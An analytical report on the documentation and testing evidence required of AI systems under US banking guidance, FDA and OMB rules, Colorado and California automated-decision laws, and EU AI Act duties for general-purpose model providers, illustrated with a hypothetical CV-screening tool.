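| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | "Complex" quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative or agentic AI |
| Harm considered | Financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works | "Adequate", with no stated level of detail |
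| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it is used |
| Vendor models | The bank should require evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the product | The bank should understand, validate and monitor the product |

The new passage on documentation is two sentences long. It mentions benefits to the bank, such as continuity when staff leave or a model needs repair, but drops the useful test of whether someone unfamiliar with the model could follow the documentation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on model risk management and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

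The narrower idea of harm can leave out losses to borrowers. If a model wrongly refuses 500 people who would have repaid, they may lose the chance to buy a home, while the bank loses some interest, which may be too little for it to treat the model as important.

The regulators cut back the guidance because they wanted banks to put more effort into models that could do more damage. A yearly review of a minor model can waste an expert's time. The guidance still recommends more rigorous oversight of important models, but it sets no minimum for documentation, so two banks could keep very different files on the same credit model and both call them adequate.

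The guidance's legal force has also changed, at least on paper. Failure to follow the 2026 guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote preserves the regulators' power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. An examiner therefore cannot object to a missing validation report merely because the guidance recommends one, but could object if the bank had risked billions on a model nobody had checked.

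The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) warns banks not to rely too heavily on this. It notes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found the 2011 guidance to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That finding supports the warning less than it seems to, because the Act's definition of a rule is broad enough to include nonbinding statements of policy, and the GAO was deciding whether Congress should have had the chance to review the document. The column is more convincing when it predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test their AI, whatever the guidance covers.

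### Generative AI falls outside the guidance

The regulators excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. If a bank used the CV tool to hire its own staff, the guidance would not apply, because the tool relies on a language model.

A single decision can depend on both a model the guidance covers and one it doesn't. For example, a bank might use a language model to read payslips and pass each applicant's income to a conventional credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but not the language model, although misreading $3,000 as $8,000 could decide the loan. A careful validator would still find such an error, because testing the credit model includes assessing the quality of its inputs.

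According to the American Banker column, the American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. The column agrees that rules designed for statistical models fit language models badly, but objects that the regulators removed the framework without replacing it. Both points have merit. A bank can hardly assess the statistical theory behind a language model's answer to a customer, but it can check 500 answers and count the wrong ones. The regulators could have kept outcomes analysis for generative AI and dropped the parts of the framework that don't fit.

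The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with its examiners' framework, which mainly concerns generative and agentic AI. It ranks uses by the consequences of failure, not by technical sophistication. A simple agent that can send payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before deploying a system and after a material change. The list includes the system's purpose, the tasks it is not designed for, the data it can access, the actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. Validation may need to account for "non-determinism", where the same input can produce different results, as in the reversals the CV vendor found between Monday and Thursday. The law firm also notes that monitoring may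 cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

The framework creates no enforceable requirements, which is why the word "may" is important. It is also only for OCC examiners, so it does not fill the gap for banks that the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervises.

In April, the three regulators promised to request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have published the request by early December, as the OCC (2026) list of bulletins up to 2 December does not include it. Any new guidance is probably some way off, because the regulators would use the request to gather views before deciding whether to act, as The Daily Record (2026) explained. In May, however, the law firm Goodwin (2026) took the promise as a sign that formal guidance was coming.

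The regulators have moved faster on suppliers. In September, they and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance on managing outside companies (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The OCC extended the comment period in November. The final text could matter a good deal to banks that get their language models from outside suppliers.

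### What bank examiners can do with poor evidence

Bank examiners read these documents during inspections, but the public normally cannot, because examination findings are confidential. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now raise AI in every routine examination. As of the summer, they were mostly gathering facts and had not required particular practices.

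Bank regulators' questions go beyond accuracy. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

If the evidence is poor, an examiner can discuss it with the bank or issue a "matter requiring attention", a written criticism that the bank must address. More serious failures can lead to formal orders and fines. The OCC issued a final rule in August on unsafe practices and matters requiring attention. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that made such criticism harder to issue and escalate. The senator warned that those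 policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

Credit law gives applicants firmer protection than any of this guidance. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses someone must be able to give the specific principal reasons, however complex its model is. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a trade blog post, recommends that auditors sample AI-assisted refusals and compare the stated reasons with the factors that determined each decision. This is a good test of both the records and the model. If the bank told an applicant that their income was too low, but its log shows that the model misread the payslip, the stated reason would correctly describe the model's calculation but not the applicant's income.

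### What the FDA wants to see before sale

A manufacturer of AI-enabled medical software usually needs FDA authorization before selling it. The most common route for AI devices is a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market.

The FDA released draft guidance on these submissions, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on 6 January 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, how experts established the right answers and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. The test data should be independent of the training data. Otherwise, a model could score well by recognising features of a particular hospital's scanner.

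Manufacturers should also report performance for relevant subgroups, such as age groups, and the uncertainty around each result. For example, a hypothetical product that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might find 92 of 100 cases in the test, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) of about 85% to 96%. Among patients over 80, it might find 17 of 20 cases, or 85%, with a wider interval of about 62% to 97%.

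A reviewer could not tell from those figures whether the software works worse for older patients. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, the manufacturer would need about 200 confirmed cases in people over 80. Collecting them may be slow and expensive, but without them the subgroup figure is nearly useless, and a reviewer could not see that from a file that omitted the interval.

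The draft suggests a post-sale monitoring plan that explains how the manufacturer will detect a drop in performance, find the cause, release a correction and inform users. Hospitals differ in their equipment and patients, so a product that passed its original tests can still perform badly in a hospital that buys it.

The guidance still appears to be a draft as of early December 2026. The FDA put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority topics. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final.

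Even final FDA guidance would be nonbinding, like the banking guidance, but ignoring it has more serious consequences. FDA reviewers read the evidence before a device is sold and can pause a 510(k) review to request more. The manufacturer then normally has 180 days to reply. If the reply is still inadequate, the FDA can refuse clearance, and the company cannot legally sell the device. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to supply subgroup results even though the guidance recommending them is a draft.

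Doctors and patients see much less than FDA reviewers do, because the full submission stays largely confidential. The FDA publishes summaries of cleared devices, and the draft includes an example summary with a "model card", a short account of a model's purpose, data and performance. A hospital could use the card to check whether the test patients resembled its own.

After sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices. As with the CV tool, a gradual loss of accuracy could go unreported. A doctor who relies on the software may not realise that it missed a collapsed lung.

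### Federal agencies' own systems

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The system's output must be "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety, or have a legal, material or binding effect on them, according to the definition quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. A federal agency's use of the CV tool to choose whom to interview could well meet that definition.

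The agency must test such a system before using it, complete an impact assessment, and then monitor it for performance and harmful effects, according to ML Strategies (2025). The tests should reflect the conditions in which staff will use the system. If the vendor will not share its model, the agency can enter its own test CVs and judge the answers.

The impact assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, and its effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it. OMB sets no minimum accuracy, so the agency has to decide how accurate the system must be.

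The public gets only part of this record. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, along with their risk determinations and any waivers from the minimum practices, with reasons, as Hunton explains. The memorandum does not require them to publish the full test reports or impact assessments. A reader of an inventory might learn that an agency uses a CV-screening tool but not how many suitable applicants the tool rejected in testing.

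Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had prepared. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified systems or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

The agency's own officials are the main readers of the evidence, and OMB can ask for it. If a high-impact system does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop or pause its use unless it grants a waiver. This is stricter in principle than what banks face, since a bank can usually keep using a model while it fixes the paperwork. But the agency that wants to use the system also decides whether the evidence is good enough, and no outside body has to approve the system first.

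The agency also decides whether the system is high-impact. It could argue that a CV tool's output is not a principal basis for hiring decisions because a recruiter makes every decision and the output is only advisory. That argument should fail if the logs record recruiters confirming rejections in three seconds, as Recruiter 14 did. An agency that accepts it anyway avoids the testing and monitoring that might have shown how often the tool was wrong.

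## US state laws on automated decisions

Private employers that use the CV-screening tool in Denver or Los Angeles have duties under state law, although they do not have to follow the White House memorandum. Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, and California's employment rules have applied since October 2025. All three require records or disclosures, but none sets a minimum accuracy.

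### Which systems Colorado covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, regulates technology that processes personal data and produces an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The law exempts calculators, spell-checkers and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review.

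A tool is covered only if it "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The CV tool will usually meet that test. Medical devices under FDA oversight are exempt, and many insurers and health-care providers are largely exempt, except when they act as employers. Zweifel-Keegan points out that there is no exemption for small companies or nonprofits.

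### What the vendor must tell employers

The vendor must give each employer:

- a statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the vendor knows them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information the employer needs for its explanations to applicants.

This list is weak because vendors have to report only "known" limitations. If the vendor never measured accuracy for people with career breaks, it does not know that the tool gets only 82% of them right, so it has no such limitation to report. A competitor that ran the test would have to tell its customers the result, so the law gives an advantage to vendors that test less.

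The duty to report changes is stronger. A developer must notify deployers within a reasonable time of any update it "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or performance. That could cover the language model update that made the CV tool stricter, because a vendor that always requests "the latest model" should expect such changes. The notice would not have to include new test results.

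### Three years of records

The vendor must keep its records, including version identifiers, changelogs and update notices, for three years after creating them. An employer must keep the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years after each decision. The statute does not expressly require either to keep CVs, the tool's outputs or test reports.

The vendor's retention period can also end years before the employer's. If the vendor writes the changelog for version 3.2 in September 2027, it may delete that changelog in September 2030. An employer that uses version 3.2 to reject someone in September 2030 must keep its own records until September 2033. For most of that time, the employer's records could name a version that nobody can still describe.

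### What a rejected applicant can demand

Employers must tell applicants in advance that they use such a tool, although a prominent public notice is enough. They must also explain a rejection to the applicant within 30 days and include a way to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

The applicant can then ask the employer to correct factual errors and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to overturn the decision. They must also look at the relevant primary evidence and not default to the tool's answer, so Recruiter 14's three-second confirmation would not qualify.

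The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have the dates of their last job corrected if the tool misread them, but can only ask for a review if the tool read everything correctly and undervalued a career break. The statute does not require employers to count how often these reviews reverse the tool's decisions, although they could learn a lot from doing so.

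### What Colorado dropped

SB 24-205 of 2024, the law that SB 26-189 replaced, never took effect. It would have produced much better evidence of reliability. Developers would have had to document how they evaluated a system's performance before supplying it, and to disclose reasonably foreseeable limitations as well as known ones. Deployers, apart from some with fewer than 50 employees, would have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment that included the metrics they used to evaluate performance. The law firm Davis Polk lists the programme and the assessment among the new law's omissions, along with the duty of reasonable care regarding algorithmic discrimination.

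Employers had complained about the burden, and Proskauer, another law firm, called the old requirements "onerous". The requirements did create some waste. If 500 large employers bought the same CV tool, each would have written its own assessment every year, mostly from information the vendor had supplied. The new law had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

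Supporters can also argue that the lighter law helps people more directly, because a rejected applicant who learns what the tool did can challenge a mistake within weeks, while an impact assessment might go unread. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the law as shifting attention from the technology to its outcomes.

A single applicant cannot discover that a tool rejects 24% of suitable people. Someone has to collect the figures, and SB 26-189 does not require anyone to do so. The complaint about duplication is a good reason to have the vendor test the tool once for all its customers, but not to stop requiring evidence.

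Companies still have some incentive to test. Colorado's discrimination laws apply to both vendors and employers, and fault is divided between them according to how responsible each was. The new statute also voids most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027 but did not appear to have published the final version by early December. Davis Polk says the law's start date depends on those rules, but the statute contains no such condition.

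The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) said that developers' instructions should explain how to monitor a tool, including by analysing aggregate data where appropriate, but it did not require developers to disclose tests. Employers would also have to keep records to prove they had complied, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips.

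The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked whether developers should have to disclose any testing they had done, including its methods and results, or admit that they had done none. Such a rule would add little burden and would largely remove the advantage of not testing, because few employers would want a hiring tool that its developer admits it has never tested.

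The notice also proposed two tests for whether a tool materially influences a decision. The broader test excludes an output only if its effect was trivial. The narrower test may also exclude an output if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the October draft uses the narrower test.

That draft still presumes influence when the decision-maker reviewed the output and reached a matching decision. Crenshaw objects, with some justification, that this confuses correlation with causation. If a recruiter and the tool each rejected 70% of applicants at random, they would agree on rejecting about 49 of every 100. But the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. A log of what the recruiter opened, and for how long, would help show this,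 so the presumption gives employers a reason to keep better logs than the statute requires.

Another provision would let applicants see the final score or recommendation the tool gave them. Crenshaw warns that people could use scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. Scores could also reveal an unreliable tool. If someone sent the same CV twice for the same vacancy and scored 71 and 44, they would have direct evidence of inconsistency, which almost no other document in Colorado would give them.

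Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the end of October, technology and banking groups, among others, objected to the short time for compliance, while the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. The attorney general's office had already said that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". It may not have the staff to do much more, since the legislature gave it $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the law would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

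### California's privacy regulations

California's privacy regulations cover fewer employers because they apply only to businesses that meet one of the thresholds in the state's privacy law, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or personal data on 100,000 consumers or households.

The tool must also make the decision without real human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore don't apply to an employer whose recruiters read the CVs, but they probably do apply if the recruiters just click "confirm" after three seconds.

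A covered employer must explain the tool before using it, including what information affects the output and how the employer uses that output. It must also offer applicants either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Afterwards, applicants can request the output and an explanation of how the tool produced it.

An exception covers tools that employers use solely to assess whether someone can do the job, if the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. This is the closest any of these state rules comes to requiring proof of reliability. An employer that relied on the exception would need some evidence if the state challenged it, but the regulations do not specify a test. The CV vendor's 90% figure might not be enough, because it measures only agreement with recruiters.

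Covered employers must also write a risk assessment before they start using such a tool for significant decisions. For uses that began before 2026, the deadline is 31 December 2027. The assessment must describe the tool's logic, including its assumptions or limitations, and the employer's planned safeguards, which may include accuracy checks but don't have to. Employers must send the first summaries of their assessments to the state's privacy agency by 1 April 2028, and the agency can demand the full assessments.

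### California's employment records

The employment rules, which California's Civil Rights Council wrote under the state's anti-discrimination law, are more useful for checking a tool after it has been used. Employers must keep an automated system's input data and results, along with any data used to customise it for a particular employer, for at least four years.

That is eight times the EU's minimum for logs, so an investigator would have much longer to compare the answers that identical CVs received.

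California's rules do not require employers to test their tools. In a discrimination case, however, the quality, recency and results of any bias testing are relevant evidence, as is a lack of testing, so an employer that does not look for problems takes a legal risk. In Colorado, by contrast, a vendor that does not look for problems may have fewer known limitations to list. New York City does require bias audits of hiring tools, but these compare selection rates between groups and do not measure accuracy.

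| Rules | Start | Main documents | How long | Evidence that the tool works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed) | Never took effect | Developer's account of its evaluation; deployer's impact assessments | Deployers: three years after final use | Required, with no minimum score |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Known limitations, update notices, explanations to applicants | Three years | Not required |
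| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 for notices and opt-outs | Notices and risk assessments | Risk assessments: at least five years | Needed in practice to use the hiring exception |
| California employment rules | 1 October 2025 | Inputs, outputs and customisation data | Four years | Not required, but bias tests count in court |

### The lawsuit and the federal campaign

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general over the 2024 act on 9 April 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It argued that an AI model is a protected form of expression, as LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) reports. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

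The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes. Colorado repealed that duty 20 days later, so little of the argument applies to the new law. xAI's argument about expression may be more relevant, because the new law still compels developers to write disclosures.

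Accounts differ on how enforcement of the old act stopped. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, while the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the act over the summer. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the lawsuit as ongoing and enforcement as still suspended. Pausing enforcement of the repealed act would not by itself stop SB 26-189 from taking effect on 1 January.

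The lawsuit fits a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and the White House published a framework for national legislation in March 2026. The Commerce Department was also supposed to evaluate the state laws, but had not published the results by the spring, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026).

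A court or Congress can cancel a state law, but an executive order cannot. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado and California rules to take effect on 1 January. Even if xAI wins its Colorado case, an employer that uses the CV tool in both states would have to comply with California's rules, because the case does not challenge them.

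## Documents about the general-purpose model underneath

Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions mostly concern the vendor and the employers that use its tool. But much of the tool's behaviour comes from the underlying language model, which the vendor knows much less about than the company that trained it does.

The EU has regulated the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, more than two years before the CV vendor's duties begin. Lawmakers did this because companies that build on a model need to understand it well, both to integrate it into their products and to meet their own legal duties (European Commission, *Recital 101* of the AI Act).

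### What authorities get and what the vendor gets

The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes two sets of documents. The company that provides the model must write a technical file for the AI Office and national authorities, who receive it only if they ask. It must also make information available to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page lists the minimum contents of the technical file, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information for companies building on the model.

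| Information about the model | Authorities (Annex XI) | The CV vendor (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Formats of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with their maximum size |
| Data used for training and testing | Type, origin, amount, selection and checks for bias | Type, origin and preparation |
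| Design choices and what the model optimises for | Yes | Not listed |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Not listed |
| Evaluation results, metrics and how the company looks for limitations | Listed only for models with systemic risk | Not listed |
| Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave | Listed only for models with systemic risk, where applicable | Not listed |

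The vendor would learn how long a CV the model can accept, but not how often the model misreads one. The acceptable use policy may be the most important item on its list, because a policy that forbids automated hiring decisions would rule out the product.

Article 53 is broader than the annexes. The authorities' file must contain the results of the model's evaluation, whether or not the model poses a systemic risk. The information for builders must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with the Act, and Annex XII sets only the minimum. A vendor could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations from a list of file formats, and the model company could reply that the same article protects its trade secrets. The vendor has the better argument on the wording, but it may not be able to replace the model company if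 they disagree.

Neither set of documents is required for a model released under a free and open-source licence with public parameters, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A vendor that builds on such a model may therefore get less documentation, but it can keep its own copy, which nobody else can update or withdraw, and repeat its tests on the same version years later.

### The Model Documentation Form

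Most of this information fits on a form in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that model companies can sign. Companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but following the Code gives them no presumption of conformity.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item with its intended readers. The model company gives builders their items without being asked. Authorities must request theirs through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. If an Irish authority investigating the CV tool wanted to know how the model company trained the model, it would ask the AI Office to ask the company. The authority would have to keep the answer confidential, so it could know about a weakness in the model that the tool's vendor did not know about.

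### The model report for the most capable models

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from a model's unusually strong capabilities and could spread widely through the products built on it. The law presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the model's maker to evaluate it (including through adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

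Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter also write two documents for the AI Office. One of them, the framework, explains how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. It must also name who is responsible for that work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

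The safety and security model report covers one model, and the company normally submits it by the model's release. It describes how the model behaves, what the risk evaluations found and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to measure an error rate, but they let the AI Office check whether the company scored answers sensibly, which is more than Annex IV requires of the CV vendor.

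The report would still be little use for hiring, because the Code concentrates on risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model. The vendor also has no right to read it. Signatories publish summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states require similar documents from the largest developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient, as quoted in the compliance dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026).

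California and New York both require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The Paypers describes the Illinois law as similar, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law adds yearly outside audits from 2028.

Unlike the EU model report, the published frameworks are available to the CV vendor, but they concern catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model update that made the CV tool reject about 1,260 additional suitable people would fall far below that threshold, so the developer would have nothing to report.

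California also requires a shorter public report with each new frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses, supported languages and general restrictions on use. A vendor would learn from it whether the model is meant to handle Polish CVs, but not how well it handles them.

### Written agreements under Article 25

The vendor has a better chance of getting useful evidence through its contract. The amended rule on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires written agreements with suppliers to cover the information and help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplies covered by the rule, so a model company can no longer argue that its product is not included.

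In March, the European Parliament's negotiators provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to model companies and penalise breaches (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*). The final amendment made breaches of Article 25's cooperation duties punishable by fines.

The article leaves the contents of the agreement to the two companies, which seldom have equal bargaining power. A model company with 50,000 customers might offer the CV vendor a standard contract that refers only to its public documentation. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but companies would not have to use them. For hiring tools, the duty starts on the same day the vendor's technical file is due, so the vendor has to negotiate before the law gives it much leverage.

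Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that suppliers should at least hand over any information relevant to compliance that the provider cannot reasonably obtain itself. Under that standard, the CV vendor could not demand an accuracy figure for CVs, because it can measure accuracy itself. It could ask about planned updates, known faults and perhaps the model company's own test methods. Schnurr warns that suppliers may treat performance data as commercially sensitive, and proposes confidentiality agreements or a trusted outside body that checks the data without passing it on.

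Many vendors have no contract with the model company because they get the model through a cloud service. Schnurr recommends that each company in the chain obtain information from its own supplier and pass it down, and that the legal duty apply only between companies with a direct contract. This is more practical than making the CV vendor sign agreements with companies it may not be able to identify. But Article 25 specifies little about what the cloud company can demand from the model company, so the vendor could have a legal right to information its supplier doesn't have.

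### Known limitations and failure modes

Article 25 has a stronger rule for when another company takes over as the provider of an existing AI system. This happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Suppose the vendor had built its tool on a general-purpose chat assistant instead of renting a bare language model. Schnurr explains that the vendor would become the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the assistant's purpose to screening applicants.

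The assistant's original provider would then have to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and, where relevant, give the vendor technical access for testing.

The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses under the rule on written agreements, unless they have marketed the product for such a use or otherwise accepted it. That limit is sensible, since a company should not be able to advertise its assistant to recruiters and forbid recruitment in its terms of use.

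The word "known" weakens this duty, as it does in Colorado. But a supplier with thousands of customers hears about failures even if it doesn't test for them, so the duty is more useful here than it would be for a small vendor.

### How much model makers disclose

*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael et al., 2026) measured how much of this information is public. The researchers work at Bundesdruckerei, a German company that supplies secure technology to public authorities. Between March and May 2026, they examined 39 models from 13 providers. They wrote 21 questions based on the Code's transparency chapter and its form, then looked for answers on the providers' websites and in their model cards and technical publications.

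A clear, verifiable answer earned two points, a partial answer one and a missing answer none, and a model could score up to 42. One researcher did most of the scoring by hand, and a second scored some of the models separately. The team also built an AI agent to score everything from the same sources. The agent's scores initially differed from the researchers' on 27.4% of the 819 answers. After the team corrected scores and wrote clearer scoring notes, that fell to 16.2%, which is still high enough that a difference of a point or two between models means little.

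Scores ranged from 18 to 38. Companies were generally good at identifying their models and describing their architecture, but poor at explaining how they had reduced bias or protected training data. The average score for computing power and energy was only 11.5% of the available points, and companies gave no figure for the energy used to train 33 of the 39 models.

Companies that had signed the Code scored only slightly higher than those that had not, mainly because they said more about intended uses and deployment. The difference may also be partly due to the scoring, because one of the 21 questions was whether the company had signed the Code.

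A low score does not show that a company broke the law, because the form lets companies reserve many of the answers for the AI Office, and they may share others privately with customers. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what developers disclose after release, likewise says that its low scores reflect missing public information, not misconduct. But a vendor choosing between models before signing a contract may have only public information to use.

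Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has similar results. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31, though the two years are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed the questions. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, seven submitted their own reports and the Stanford team prepared the other six (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open, which is mildly encouraging for the CV vendor.

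### Would any of this show how well the model screens CVs?

None of the required documents has to include the model's accuracy on CVs, or how often it changes its answer when it reads the same CV twice. In the German study, a model could likewise earn all 42 points without its maker publishing an error rate, because the questions cover what a model is and how its maker built it.

Expecting the model company to test every possible use would be unreasonable. The result also depends on the vendor's prompt, the type of job and the score an applicant needs for an interview, none of which the model company controls. A general figure for CV screening could even mislead an employer that assumed it applied to warehouse jobs in Dublin.

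A model's general reputation is no substitute for testing it on the intended task. Dalerci and colleagues also asked models how German political parties had answered questions about their policies. GPT-4o Mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, was right 67.1% of the time, and the larger GPT-4o was right 62.4% of the time. Both models are now old, but a vendor that had simply bought the larger one would have got the less accurate model for this task. The researchers asked each model each question only once, so the test does not show whether the answers were consistent.

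The vendor therefore has to test the model itself. Once recruiters have labelled the 2,000 test CVs, trying another model costs little more than the fee for using it. What the vendor can't easily find this way is a rare fault that the model company already knows about. A weak notice of limitations, like many that companies publish, might read:

> The model can make mistakes. Users should check important information.

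A useful one, with invented figures, would be more specific:

> In documents of five pages or more, the model sometimes ignores the last page. This affected 6% of such documents in our tests. Shorter documents were not affected.

If 100 of the vendor's 2,000 test CVs had five pages or more, the fault would affect about six of them. The vendor would probably never notice those six among the tool's 200 errors. Across a million applications a year with the same share of long CVs, the model would ignore part of the work history of about 3,000 people. With the notice, the vendor could fix the problem in an afternoon by splitting long CVs into shorter sections.

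A model company could write such a notice without revealing trade secrets or testing any CVs, and one notice would save every vendor from having to find the fault itself. Yet Article 25 expressly requires disclosure of failure modes only when another company takes over as the provider of an existing AI system. A vendor that rents only the model has to rely on the general wording of Article 53 or negotiate a contract that includes the same information. Lawmakers could close that gap by adding known failure modes to Annex XII. The Commission can also amend that annex, but only in light of technological developments.

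## Where legal wording and testing practice part

Even if the model company warned the CV vendor that its model ignores the last page of 6% of long documents, the vendor would have to decide whether 6% is acceptable. Article 15 of the AI Act will govern that decision from December 2027, but it sets no maximum error rate.

### What Article 15 leaves open

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must withstand outsiders' attempts to manipulate them.

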